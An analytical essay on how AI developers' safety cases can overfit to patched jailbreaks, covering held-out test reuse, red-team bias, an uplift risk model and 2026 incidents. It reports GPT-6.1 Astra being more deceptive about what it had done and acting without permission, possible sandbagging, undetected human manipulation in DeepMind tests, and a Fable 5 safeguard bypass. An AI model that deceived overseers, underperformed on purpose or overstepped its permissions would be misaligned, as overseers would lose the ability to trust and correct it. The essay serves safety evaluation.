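A reviewer can check for a fitted argument mostly with records that a careful developer already keeps:

| Sign | What to ask for | A reassuring answer |
|---|---|---|
| The tests repeat old findings | The source and date of every test case | Many cases come from families that aren't in the log |
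| The claims name particular attacks | All earlier versions of the claims | When a subclaim became narrower, so did the claims above it |
| A patch closed every defeater | What each log entry changed in the argument | Some entries changed an inference, an estimate or the red team |
| The same data served for repair and testing | Who or what produced each set, and who saw it | Different people or programs produced them |
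| No result could count against the case | Results that would make the developer give up a claim | Dated predictions, including some that failed |

Models tend to end up with perfect scores on tests of known attacks. In OpenAI's test of instructions hidden in material from connected apps, GPT-5.1 scored 0.649, GPT-5.2 scored 0.971, and GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored 1.000. OpenAI acknowledges that its latest models have saturated the commonly used robustness tests. A model could get a perfect score because it resists hidden instructions in general or only because it has learned to resist the ones in the test. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.910 against stronger attacks of the same type, aimed at web search and at calls to other programs. A reviewer who finds only perfect scores should ask for a test that the system sometimes fails.

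A test built from an older model's failures has a different bias. OpenAI built its main benchmark for disallowed content around cases that its existing models handled poorly. That is a good way to find out whether those weaknesses remain, but it can flatter a new model. Suppose an old model and a new one each fail on 2% of all requests, and their failures are unrelated. On a test made up of the old model's failures, the old model scores 0% and the new one about 98%, though neither is safer than the other. (OpenAI draws no such conclusion. It reports that GPT-5.6 does about as well on this benchmark as earlier models, except on gore.)

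A reviewer can check the wording of a claim by crossing out the names of attacks and seeing what is left. The company may have begun with "the assistant refuses however the user words the request" and ended with "the assistant refuses forbidden requests in Welsh, in roleplay and in disguised text". The second claim may well be true, but it covers nothing once the names are crossed out. A narrower claim is fine if the claims that depend on it are narrower too. DeepMind's safety case had a similar mismatch, though patching didn't cause it. Its top claim was that the model couldn't cause severe harm even if misaligned, but most of the argument concerned harm through scheming.

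Published standards make it easy to write claims around named attacks. Alongside its leaderboard, FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which defines attacks that a frontier model should withstand with only the defences that other developers already run. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes the standard as a floor, meaning that failing it is informative but meeting it doesn't certify a model as secure. A developer that cites the standard to support a claim about all attacks is using it for a purpose it wasn't designed for.

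A reviewer can quickly check the log of defeaters by sorting its entries by whether the system, a measured number, an inference, a claim or the red team changed. If twelve findings led to twelve patches and nothing else, the developer has treated the findings as evidence only about the assistant, and not about its own reasoning. All twelve might have been local faults, such as a safeguard left off on one server, but then the log should give a local cause for each. If outsiders found several of the jailbreaks first, at least one entry should record lower confidence in the red team.

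Overlap between the data used for repair and testing is harder to spot when the attacks differ but come from the same source. OpenAI trained a model called GPT-Red to attack other models with hidden instructions, then used it to train GPT-5.6 to resist such attacks. In August 2026 it added an evaluation of GPT-5.6 to the system card, with GPT-Red as the attacker. GPT-Red can generate new attacks, so the evaluation doesn't merely repeat those used in training, and it makes sense to test against the strongest attacker available. But because GPT-5.6 was trained against GPT-Red, a low success rate for GPT-Red's attacks is good evidence that GPT-5.6 resists GPT-Red and weaker evidence that it resists other attackers. The reviewer should ask for results against an attacker that played no part in the training.

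The reviewers of DeepMind's case recommend that developers state what evidence would weaken or overturn their conclusion, and which changes to the model or its use would invalidate the case. For the chat assistant, the company might write: "Skilled testers who are new to the system will need at least 40 hours to find a universal jailbreak. If any of them needs less than 20, we withdraw the estimate." A prediction that the assistant will refuse the patched request is so unlikely to fail that it provides little evidence. If all thirty of a developer's predictions come true, the reviewer should check how many could realistically have failed.

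### The patching exception

In Clymer and colleagues' example safety case for misuse, the hypothetical developer does not train against the red team's queries "except via vulnerability patching", so that the safeguards do not overfit to the red team's strategies. This rule is part of the evidence that the red team is better at evasion than the attackers.

The exception for daily retraining lets in most of the red-team attacks that the rule is meant to keep out of the training data. The retraining uses jailbreaks identified by the output classifier, reported on the internet or submitted to a bounty programme. But the bounty participants are part of the red team, alongside paid contractors, and patching also runs during the red team's own tests. The red team's successful attacks therefore go into the training data, and the rule mainly keeps out the failed ones, which are probably the least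 useful for training the safeguards.

Suppose the red team knows three families of jailbreak and at first needs ten hours to get past the safeguards. The developer trains the safeguards on every successful attack. Six months later the team needs 60 hours, and the developer puts 60 hours into its risk model. A novice who thinks of a fourth family still needs only ten. The evidence about the team's skill, pay and access is still accurate, but the team's time is no longer a cautious estimate of an attacker's, because the safeguards have had six months of training against the team's own attacks.

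The developer has good reasons for the exception. Leaving a known jailbreak open to protect a measurement would be irresponsible, and real attackers will face the patched system too. If most attackers use the same three families, the rise from 10 hours to 60 is real. Clymer and colleagues also recommend a diverse red team and would drop contractors who do much worse than the others. Dropping them could help if the developer replaced people who had run out of ideas with people who had different ones. It could also remove someone whose approach is slow but unusual.

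Reusing a red team can also bias the estimate the other way. Clymer and colleagues point out that in a continuous evaluation, red-teamers will eventually get requests they have already had answered. Since they know what a correct answer looks like, they can more easily spot and correct the assistant's mistakes, so evasion looks easier than it is for a real attacker. They may also get bored and stop looking for new attacks, which makes evasion look harder. There is no reason to expect these effects to cancel out.

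A developer can keep patching and still get a fair measurement if it measures before each round of patches. It brings in skilled people whose jailbreaks have never gone into the training data, records how long they take to break the model, and then patches whatever they found. Those people can join the regular red team afterward, but the developer has to find new people for the next measurement. If the newcomers also need about 60 hours, the patches probably work beyond the attacks that prompted them, but if they need only ten, the risk model should use ten hours.

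### Why a held-out test wears out

Finding new people for every measurement is expensive, so a developer may reuse one held-out test after each repair. This stops working once the developer uses the results to choose the next repair, because the system then depends on the test, even if no test case enters the training data (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015, *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*).

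They demonstrated this with random data. They generated 20,000 records, each with 10,000 random numbers and a label that amounts to a coin flip. The numbers contain no information about the label, so no classifier can truly do better than 50%. The steps were:

1. Split the records into a training half and a held-out half.
2. For each of the 10,000 columns, measure how strongly the number correlates with the label in each half.
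3. Keep a column only if its correlation points the same way in both halves and is large enough in both.
4. Build a simple classifier from the 500 remaining columns with the strongest correlations in the training half.

The classifier scored over 63% on both the training half and the held-out half, though its true accuracy was 50%. The held-out half was used only to check columns, but checking thousands of them was enough to select columns that fit it by chance. A developer does something similar if it tries several repairs each month, keeps whichever does best on the same set of held-out jailbreaks, and then cites the score on that set in the safety case.

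The same work puts an upper limit on this effect. Suppose a test would give a misleading result with probability *β* for a repair chosen without any feedback from the test. After *k* bits of feedback, such as *k* pass-or-fail answers, the developer could have seen any of 2ᵏ sequences of answers, so the probability of a misleading result is at most 2ᵏ × *β*. If *β* is 1%, the limit rises to 32% after five answers and exceeds 100% after seven, when it no longer provides any guarantee.

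The limit grows more slowly if the developer agrees to retire the test after its first fail. Twenty rounds can then produce only 21 different records (a fail in any one of the rounds, or none), so the limit is 21 × 1%, or 21%, instead of about a million times 1%. These figures are all worst cases, and the test may stay reliable for much longer if the developer isn't trying to beat it. But after a red-team exercise, the developer usually gets the full text of each successful attack, which is thousands of bits, too many for this kind of limit to offer any protection.

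Until this work, the only known safe approach was to collect a new held-out set whenever earlier results had influenced the next step. Dwork and colleagues added a method in which the analyst can query the held-out set only through a program. If the score on the held-out set is close to the score on the training set, the analyst learns only that. If it isn't, the analyst gets the held-out score with random noise added, and uses up part of a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering. On the random data, this prevented the false 63%. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) points out that every failed check still leaks some information about the held-out set.

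For a chat assistant, an outside body could keep a sealed set of attacks and tell the developer only whether their success rate is close to the developer's own figure. The guarantees wouldn't carry over exactly, because they depend on the test cases being random draws from a fixed population, and attackers change their methods. A developer that learns only that the rates differ also can't block the attacks that worked. If one of them is dangerous, the outside body should disclose it to the developer and replace it in the sealed set.

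### Measuring the gap

If a reviewer can get only one new test, it should compare known families of attack with new ones. Suppose an outside team writes 200 new attacks from families in the developer's log and 200 from families that aren't in it. One of the known-family attacks succeeds (0.5%) and 18 of the others do (9.0%), a gap of 8.5 percentage points.

The standard error of the gap is

√(0.005 × 0.995/200 + 0.09 × 0.91/200) ≈ 0.021,

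or 2.1 points. The 95% interval is 8.5 ± 1.96 × 2.1, which runs from about 4 to 13 points. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation. A safety case that cites only the 0.5% is describing attacks the developer has already dealt with. Pooling the results gives 19 successes in 400, or 4.75%, but that figure depends on the even split between known and new families, which the testers chose.

The interval is far too narrow if the attacks aren't independent, for example if the 200 new attacks come from four families and all 18 successes are in one. The team should report results for each family.

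The gap also doesn't show how much good the repairs did. For that, the team has to run the same 400 attacks on a copy of the assistant from before the repairs. Here are two possible results:

| Success rate | Known families | New families |
|---|---|---|
| Before the repairs, company A | 40% | 10% |
| Before the repairs, company B | 40% | 40% |
| After the repairs, both companies | 0.5% | 9% |

Company A's repairs did almost nothing against new attack families, which had succeeded less often from the start. Company B's repairs generalised quite well, removing more than three quarters of the successes in families its developers had never seen. But the reviewer should reject a refusal claim based on the 0.5% at either company, because 9% of the new attacks still work.

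### Returning and new red teams

The obvious candidates to write attacks from new families are people who have tested the system before. They already know its layers, waste little time, and can tell whether an old weakness has come back. Davies said his team at AISI had spent two years testing jailbreaks with most of the frontier labs. That experience evidently didn't stop AISI from finding universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, though it had inside access and tested pre-launch versions. FAR.AI, by contrast, found none when it later tested GPT-5.6 Sol.

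A clean result is harder to interpret when the team has tested the developer's models before. FAR.AI worked with OpenAI to test GPT-5, and according to FAR.AI's *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, that work led to fixes. When FAR.AI then finds nothing in a later OpenAI model, one possible reason is that OpenAI has already fixed the kinds of flaw FAR.AI knows how to find. This may not be the main reason, since most of the techniques in the later test came from public sources. But the doubt applies to any team whose earlier findings shaped the safeguards, and it grows with each round of testing.

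New testers bring habits that the safeguards haven't been trained against, but they may find nothing simply because they don't understand the system yet. A developer can reduce this problem by giving them the technical documentation and a week to practise. The developer should hold back the log of findings at first, because people who read a list of old jailbreaks tend to start with variations on it.

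If the developer can afford both teams, each should attack the same version for the same number of hours without seeing the other's results. The most useful measure is how many families the new team finds that the returning team has missed. If the new team finds two in its first 50 hours, the returning team has a blind spot, and the safety case probably shares it. If the new team finds only failures already in the log, that is some of the best evidence a developer can offer against overfitting.

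### The Nimrod safety case

A developer can run all the right tests and still misread the results because of confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and trust evidence that fits what you already believe. The best-known example in safety cases is that of Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, killing all 14 people on board. In a later speech, Haddon-Cave (2017), the lawyer who led the official inquiry, said the fire started when fuel leaked onto hot pipes in a part of the aircraft that the crew couldn't reach and that had no automatic fire suppression.

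According to *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), the manufacturer, BAE Systems, drew up the aircraft's safety case with a Ministry of Defence project team, and QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000. The London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance* quotes passages in which the inquiry found that the case was full of errors and missed the key dangers. The inquiry blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because the type had flown successfully for 30 years. Haddon-Cave told the Piper 25 Oil & Gas UK Conference that the exercise had produced a large amount of paper declaring the aircraft safe but had missed obvious risks.

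The people writing the Nimrod safety case took thirty years of flights, a long series of passed tests, as an answer to the question they were supposed to investigate. A reviewer may find similar reasoning at an AI developer whose assistant has been public for a year with every known jailbreak fixed. If the people writing its safety case already believe the assistant is safe, each new finding looks like an exception, and a patch seems like the natural response. The Nimrod case wasn't overfitted to a series of patches, though, and one disaster, judged with hindsight, can't show how often bias ruins safety cases.

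The Nimrod safety case was flawed even though it had an independent adviser, so a reviewer should check what an outsider did, not just whether there was one. Shorter documents might also help. Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'* describes the Nimrod review's proposal for "Risk Cases", which would be succinct, easy to understand and light on documents. A 30-page argument with 24 retests in an appendix is easier to challenge than a 300-page document made up mostly of retests.

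### An outside review of DeepMind's case

The April 2026 review of DeepMind's scheming case shows what determined outsiders can do with a public document. Its six reviewers spent about four person-months in total. To counter the authors' confirmation bias, they set out to show that the system was not safe. They worked roughly in this order:

1. They studied safety-case methods.
2. Each of them read the case alone and wrote down doubts before any discussion, so that they wouldn't all fix on the same ones.
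3. They worked out what the case covered and which decision it was meant to support, and checked its structure and logic.
4. They drew up their own model of the system, with 11 components, including memory, access to tools, safety monitors and human reviewers. By their account, DeepMind's tests covered only one of these, the language model itself.
5. They listed ways in which the system could cause severe harm and developed four in detail.
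6. They weighed the evidence and searched for counterexamples, such as the CrowdStrike and Knight Capital accidents.
7. They wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the safety case doesn't justify its conclusion.

One counter-case is that the tests can't establish that the model lacks dangerous abilities, partly because DeepMind offers no proof that the model didn't underperform on purpose. Another is that the case relies on human oversight without describing it in detail. The reviewers note that in DeepMind's own tests, models swayed people's decisions 35% to 56% of the time without detection. The last is that testing a product is never enough without evidence about the organisation behind it. For example, results for one version of a model are weak evidence about the next unless the developer controls and retests the changes.

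Some steps in the review of DeepMind's case would work well for detecting overfitting, although the review didn't test them for that purpose because the case hadn't been through a run of findings and patches. The most useful step is probably counting the independent tests. DeepMind used 11 tests of situational awareness, meaning a model's knowledge of what it is and where it is running. The reviewers found that nine shared one pattern, in which the model has to realise that it can't finish a task without changing a configuration file. They put the number of distinct tests at about three. Counting the chat assistant's 25 pieces of evidence the same way would quickly reduce their number.

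It also helps to judge the evidence separately against a narrow claim and a broad one. The reviewers concluded that the awareness tests gave moderate support to the claim that current models don't reliably show the particular behaviours tested, but only weak support to the claim that the models lack the awareness that would matter in real use. In a safety case fitted to past findings, this difference in support should be very large. Writing a counter-case is also useful because someone who has to make the best argument that the assistant still answers forbidden requests will look for attacks that aren't in the log.

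Checking structure and logic would probably catch less, because a fitted case may have evidence for every claim and a patch for every defeater, all in the proper format. The reviewers also couldn't have measured a gap like the 8.5 points above, since they didn't attack the model.

The review had other limits. DeepMind clarified the top claim before the project and had a chance to comment on a draft, but otherwise had little contact with the reviewers. The reviewers had no access to internal safety documents, such as a hazard log, if any exist. They couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on a release or had published it as research, and they judged it by the stricter standard for a release. People who set out to find fault usually succeed, so a long list of objections doesn't show that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous. The reviewers attributed the gaps to the state of the field,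 not to DeepMind in particular.

A single round of review, with no exchange of arguments, took four person-months, and developers in a hurry to release a model may not wait that long. But many of the main concerns had already come up when the six reviewers combined their notes from the first solo reading. The more experienced reviewers spotted more of them, so a few experienced people could probably do much of the work in days. Reviewers should keep their first notes. When this team went back to its own at the end, it found several significant doubts that nobody had followed up, including that the case covered whether the model could scheme but not whether it was inclined to.

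## Restoring, narrowing or withdrawing the claim

Once the red team has retested a repair, someone has to decide what the developer may still claim. In the usual cycle, the developer marks the old claim as supported again, but it can instead restate the claim with less confidence or a narrower scope, rebuild the argument supporting it, or restrict the system.

### One claim written four ways

After the Welsh jailbreak, the company could rewrite its refusal subclaim about chemical weapons in any of these ways:

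| Decision | The claim afterwards | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Restore | The assistant refuses such requests, however the user words them. | A local cause, such as a safeguard left off on one server, and a check of the other servers |
| Restate | In English and 30 other languages, the assistant refuses at least 99% of such requests, for the kinds of attack tested. It blocks all other languages. Open doubt: text that mixes languages. | Held-out tests in every language on the list, and a test of the block |
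| Rebuild | A novice needs at least 40 hours to get past the safeguards, and at that cost the added risk stays below the company's threshold. | A red team better than the attackers, a risk model, and a plan for new jailbreaks |
| Restrict | The public version gives nobody detailed help with chemistry. Verified chemists can use the full version. | Tests of what the public version can still do, and of how easily an impostor passes as a chemist |

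The first row doesn't fit the Welsh finding, because the team traced that finding to gaps in two safeguard layers, not to a local fault. Even when the cause is a local fault, fixing it only restores the earlier argument, which in this case rested on 2,000 failed attempts in English.

Narrowing the claim commits the company to changing the product as well as the wording. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties every safety case to "a given context". A narrower claim describes a narrower context, so the company has to keep the assistant inside it. If the claim covers 31 languages and the assistant still answers in Basque, which isn't one of them, the claim may be true, but it no longer supports the top claim about what the public can get from the assistant.

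Lower confidence is harder to write down, because a reviewer can't check a claim like "The assistant probably refuses." A more useful entry states the unresolved doubt next to the claim, as in the second row, and gives a date by which someone will investigate it.

Rebuilding takes the most work, because the old evidence was collected for a different kind of claim. Two weeks of failed attempts can't show that a patient attacker needs 40 hours of work per person, unless the testers were skilled enough and somebody recorded their hours.

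The company can also make these decisions one at a time. It could restrict the assistant on the first day, restate the claim once it has the held-out results, and spend the next few months developing a new argument.

### Triggers set in advance

A team that has just spent three weeks on a repair is badly placed to judge whether the old claim should be restored. The company can make this easier by deciding beforehand which results would lead it to restore, narrow or withdraw the claim. Developers already do this for the largest decisions. Twelve companies had published frontier safety policies by the time of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which lists conditions for halting development among the common elements.

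OpenAI has a more specific trigger for pausing model training and testing. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting a concern. If the alert indicates a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the responsible teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

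The best feature of this rule is that uncertainty leads to a pause. If the teams had to prove danger first, an inconclusive investigation would let the activity continue. But the rule also pressures staff to dismiss alerts quickly, so someone else should later recheck a sample of the dismissed alerts.

For the most severe class of jailbreaks, by contrast, Anthropic has published a promise to begin preliminary countermeasures as soon as it has confirmed the severity. Its example is a jailbreak that attackers are already using to do devastating damage to power grids or banks. Some of the difference is reasonable, since pausing a training job inconveniences the developer, while blocking a public product cuts off its customers. But a developer that waits for confirmation should at least limit how long confirmation may take.

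For the chat assistant, the company might adopt these triggers, with invented numbers:

- Block the affected kind of request within an hour if a jailbreak appears to give practical help with a weapon, unless an expert has shown that the answer is harmless.
- Restate the claim if more than 1% of held-out attacks from any one family still succeed after a repair.
- Rebuild the argument if outsiders are first to find two universal jailbreaks within six months, or if a family produces a third finding after two repairs.
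- Restore the original wording only if the log names a local cause and someone outside the repair team has confirmed it.

A restriction also needs a condition for ending it, because the disadvantages of keeping it grow every day, while the evidence may not grow. In August 2026, OpenAI held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) while it used smaller runs to test its safeguards and gather evidence that its models behave as intended. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, after setting higher requirements for the security of the training environment. Outsiders could judge that decision more easily if the company had published the requirements when the pause began.

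Written triggers can also be too sensitive. Clymer and colleagues warn that evaluations with too many cautious assumptions may "cry wolf" and burden companies needlessly. They suggest that, before release, developers rehearse their response to a new jailbreak, which would show whether a one-hour block is realistic.

### The risk model behind a one-month deadline

The example misuse safety case has its own trigger, which is that the developer will correct a dangerous deployment within a month. To see whether a month is short enough, the developer needs to know how quickly risk grows once the safeguards stop working. Clymer and colleagues estimate this with an "uplift model", which compares the expected harm with and without the assistant.

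The model assumes that safeguards protect people only by using up attackers' time. It needs three curves, each giving a novice's chance of success after *t* days of work:

- *p*₀(*t*), with no assistant
- *p*₁(*t*), with an assistant that has no safeguards
- *p*₂(*t*), with the assistant and its safeguards

Experts estimate the first two. The third follows from the red team's results. If a novice makes *Q* useful requests a day on the unprotected assistant, *r* requests take *r*/*Q* days. If getting *r* requests past the safeguards takes a further *E*(*r*) days, then

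*p*₂(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*₁(*r*/*Q*).

In words, the novice has the same chance of success as before but reaches it later. Many will have given up by then. If *a* is the number of attempts a year, *D* the damage from a successful one, and *f*(*t*) describes how long novices keep trying, the added risk is

*aD* ∫ *p*₂(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t* − *aD* ∫ *p*₀(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*.

Suppose 100 novices a year try to carry out an attack. With an unprotected assistant, each could make one useful request a day, and each novice's chance of success would be zero for the first ten days, then rise by 0.05 percentage points a day. Evading the safeguards adds two days to every request, so progress that would have taken 30 days takes 90.

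| Days before giving up | Novices | Chance with no assistant | Chance without safeguards | Chance with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 60 | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 90 | 30 | 0.6% | 4% | 1% |
| 180 | 10 | 1.5% | 8.5% | 2.5% |
| *Expected successes a year* | | 0.33 | 2.65 | 0.55 |

The assistant adds 0.55 − 0.33 = 0.22 successful attacks a year with safeguards, and would add 2.32 without them. If the company's threshold is 0.5, the product is acceptable only with the safeguards.

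The paper's formula for the risk without the assistant uses *p*₁, the curve for the unprotected assistant, when it should apparently use *p*₀. This is probably a slip in writing out the equation, because the surrounding text defines *p*₀ for this purpose and describes the step as estimating the risk if nobody deploys the assistant. Safeguards can only delay a novice, so *p*₂ is never higher than *p*₁. Anyone who copied the printed formula would therefore never find an "added risk" above zero, and every assistant would pass. In the example, the added risk would be 0.55 − 2.65 = −2.10, which would mean that releasing the assistant prevented about two attacks a year.

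Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of the model's assumptions are false, but they think developers can make all of them cautious. One assumption is that the number of attempts stays fixed. That seems doubtful after a jailbreak becomes public, since news that an assistant will help with an attack may attract people who wouldn't otherwise have tried. A developer can allow for this by assuming more attempts from the start.

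In the simulation used to test the one-month deadline, novices start at random times and a universal jailbreak appears on a chosen day. From then on, the assistant behaves as if it had no safeguards. Novices who are already partway through keep the chance of success they have reached and progress faster from there. In the published run, risk climbs soon after the jailbreak appears but takes three months to cross the threshold, because an attack takes a long time to prepare even with full help. A developer that responds within one month therefore has two months to spare.

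The result depends on example values for the inputs, and Clymer and colleagues call the one-month limit arbitrary. They say a month would be too slow if a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within a few days.

The paper also gives two starting points for the month. In the outline of the case, the month starts when the developer notices that risk is rising towards the threshold. In the full version, it starts when the developer identifies risk above the threshold, which would allow several weeks of unacceptable risk. The first wording fits the rest of the argument better. Under either wording, the time before anyone notices the problem doesn't count towards the month, so the two spare months also have to cover slow detection.

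### When the safeguards keep failing

In the simulation, the safeguards collapse once. Suppose instead that the company takes ten days to fix each universal jailbreak, and that the next one appears 20 days after the fix. The company would meet its one-month deadline every time, but its safeguards would be down for ten of every 30 days.

In the worked example, a novice makes ten days' worth of progress during each outage and a little under seven days' worth in the 20 days after it. Over 90 days, that adds up to 50 days' worth instead of 30. The chances of success in the last column of the table rise to about 0.3%, 2% and 4.5%, and the expected number of successes rises from 0.55 to 1.25 a year. The assistant now adds 0.92 attacks a year, nearly twice the threshold. A single ten-day outage would have given each novice at most a week's extra progress.

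A safety case built on one collapse doesn't cover this. The claim about the deadline remains true throughout, so a reviewer who checks only that claim will find nothing wrong. If the company's risk model uses the average time needed for evasion over several months, outages included, the estimate will exceed the threshold and the company's own rules will require it to restrict access. If the company measures only the newly repaired version, the estimate returns to 0.22 after every fix and stays there until the next jailbreak.

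The company can repeat the simulation with several jailbreaks. This requires adding more failure dates and recovery dates to the published version, which has one date on which the safeguards fail and none on which they recover. The company can also set a limit on total downtime. In the worked example, the added risk stays below 0.5 if the safeguards are down no more than about 13% of the time. If fixes take ten days, at least 65 days must pass after each fix before the next jailbreak. If jailbreaks keep appearing 20 days after each fix, the company has to fix them in about three days.

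A matching trigger would restrict access once universal jailbreaks have been open for more than 24 of the past 180 days. The company should count from the day each jailbreak first worked, if it can find that out, because novices who know about a jailbreak can use it before the company discovers it.

### Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

Three weeks in June 2026 show how hard these decisions are when nobody has agreed on the triggers:

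- 9 June: Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and the less restricted Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of organisations.
- 12 June: the US government applied export controls to both models after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards.
- 26 June: the government approved the return of Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations.
- 30 June: the government lifted the controls. Fable 5 came back the next day.

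Tom's Hardware notes that the controls barred foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's own staff, from using either model. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

The Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 into identifying several software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic considers the finding minor. It says the technique reached only into the classifier's safety margin and unlocked routine defensive work. In Anthropic's tests, several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

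Whether the finding undermined Anthropic's safety claim depends on how the claim is worded. If the claim was that Fable 5 blocks requests to find vulnerabilities, the finding was a counterexample. But Anthropic describes Fable 5 as providing no *unique* offensive capability, meaning that attackers could get the same capability elsewhere. The comparison with other models is the right kind of evidence for that claim, and it would hold even if Anthropic had never repaired anything.

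Weaker models also found these vulnerabilities, which shows that they were fairly easy to find but not how far the technique would have got with harder ones. Anthropic says that the technique exposed no abilities at the level of Mythos 5, but its announcement doesn't describe a test on flaws that only Mythos 5 can find. Such a test would have been a better basis for calling the finding minor.

Anthropic repaired the safeguards anyway, with the new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Besides how well it handles variants, the figure leaves two things open:

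- Attackers can try again. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance, 100 attempts would succeed at least once 63% of the time. Repeated blocks may expose the attacker, however, and Anthropic says that what gets through may not be detailed enough to help.
- The announcement doesn't say how many cases there were or who wrote them.

Anthropic also cites researchers from CAISI, the government's own testers, who tested both the old and the new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". This is useful evidence for the safeguards as a whole, since CAISI has less reason than Anthropic to be generous. But it applies to the safeguards both before and after the repair, so it doesn't show that the repair improved them. If anything, it supports Anthropic's view that the original finding was minor, which makes the suspension harder to explain.

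The claim doesn't appear to have changed between 9 June and 1 July. The government restricted access, Anthropic blocked the reported technique, and access returned. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the outcome "a fragile truce". Anthropic says governments have no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak, and its proposed severity scale is partly meant to supply one.

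The parties didn't agree on what counts as a jailbreak. In a separate dispute days after the launch, a well-known hacker who goes by Pliny the Liberator claimed to have got past Fable 5's restrictions. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports Anthropic's reply that Pliny had only coaxed the model past its conversational refusals, which is possible with nearly all language models, and had not got through the separate classifiers that guard against the worst harms. Anthropic added that some of the outputs hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources.

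That may well be right, but Anthropic was judging an unfavorable finding about its own product by a definition it stated only after the finding. A developer can avoid the suspicion this raises by stating in the safety case, in advance, what a jailbreak has to achieve to count against each claim.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI faced an easier version of the decision in September 2026, because its model was still unreleased. The company had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but dropped the release after internal tests. According to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. She said it was also more likely to push ahead with a task without permission, sometimes using outside tools when that could be unsafe.

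The Amazon finding involved one technique, which Anthropic could block. OpenAI had found two tendencies that could show up in almost any task, so there was no single prompt to block. OpenAI could have trained the model against the tests it had failed, but would then have had to decide whether to believe the better scores.

Jain also said that GPT-6.1 Astra was less "lazy" than earlier models, meaning less inclined to give up on difficult tasks, but that a model that keeps going is more likely to go too far. A release rule based only on unauthorised actions would favour a model that asks permission for everything. OpenAI therefore needs to set limits on both unauthorised actions and unnecessary requests for permission before it sees the results.

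Outsiders can't tell whether it did. Jain said the model didn't quite meet the company's bar, but The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* points out that the original report didn't name the two evaluations. Outsiders would need the names, the scores and the date OpenAI set the bar to distinguish a trigger that worked as planned from a good decision made at the time. The decision was still costly, which makes it more convincing than a promise to hold back some future model.

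The claim may be made again for another model. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes the Wall Street Journal as saying that OpenAI hopes to use the same base model for further training and future GPT-6 models. Repeating the last stage of training differently may remove the deception if it arose there, but successors may inherit it if it came from the base model. A reviewer of any successor should ask for held-out tests of honesty and scope, along with the shelved model's scores on the same tests.

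### Safety cases that can stop work

OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases on the day the news about GPT-6.1 Astra came out. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", because it is harder to argue rigorously about AI models than about aircraft or nuclear plants.

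The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes several triggers in the guidelines, including thresholds that would block a run if the model too often recognises that it is being tested, and an alert that automatically pauses the run before it can do harm. thezvi reports that before a run starts, staff would write down their objections, and the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist would all have to approve it. The guidelines cover only this stage of training, not a model's use inside the company or by the public, so they wouldn't have determined what happened to GPT-6.1 Astra.

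By November, OpenAI had extended the idea. OpenAI says in its account of managing frontier risk that a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to staff use, and again before release. Raj (2026) adds in *Stopped in 35 secs* that OpenAI must link every research job that runs a model as an agent to an approved safety case. The same control system can cut off a job's access to the model.

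That link could make it much easier to withdraw a claim. In the Welsh example, the safety case is a document, and the assistant keeps running regardless of what the document contains. If a job needs an approved case to run, the company can look up every job that relies on a claim as soon as a finding undermines that claim. To get the full benefit, OpenAI would have to suspend the approval at that point, as well as when a monitor catches a model misbehaving.

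Thezvi thinks the September guidelines would be a large improvement if OpenAI followed them fully, but doubts that they would make a sufficient case for much more capable systems. Thezvi worries that they rely on listing risks, which is also the weakness of the keypad argument. Thezvi also worries about what triggers a response, and wants a model's attempt at misconduct to count as an incident even if the developer blocks it or the model abandons it. That seems right, because although a blocked attempt shows that one safeguard worked, it also counts against any claim that the model wouldn't try.
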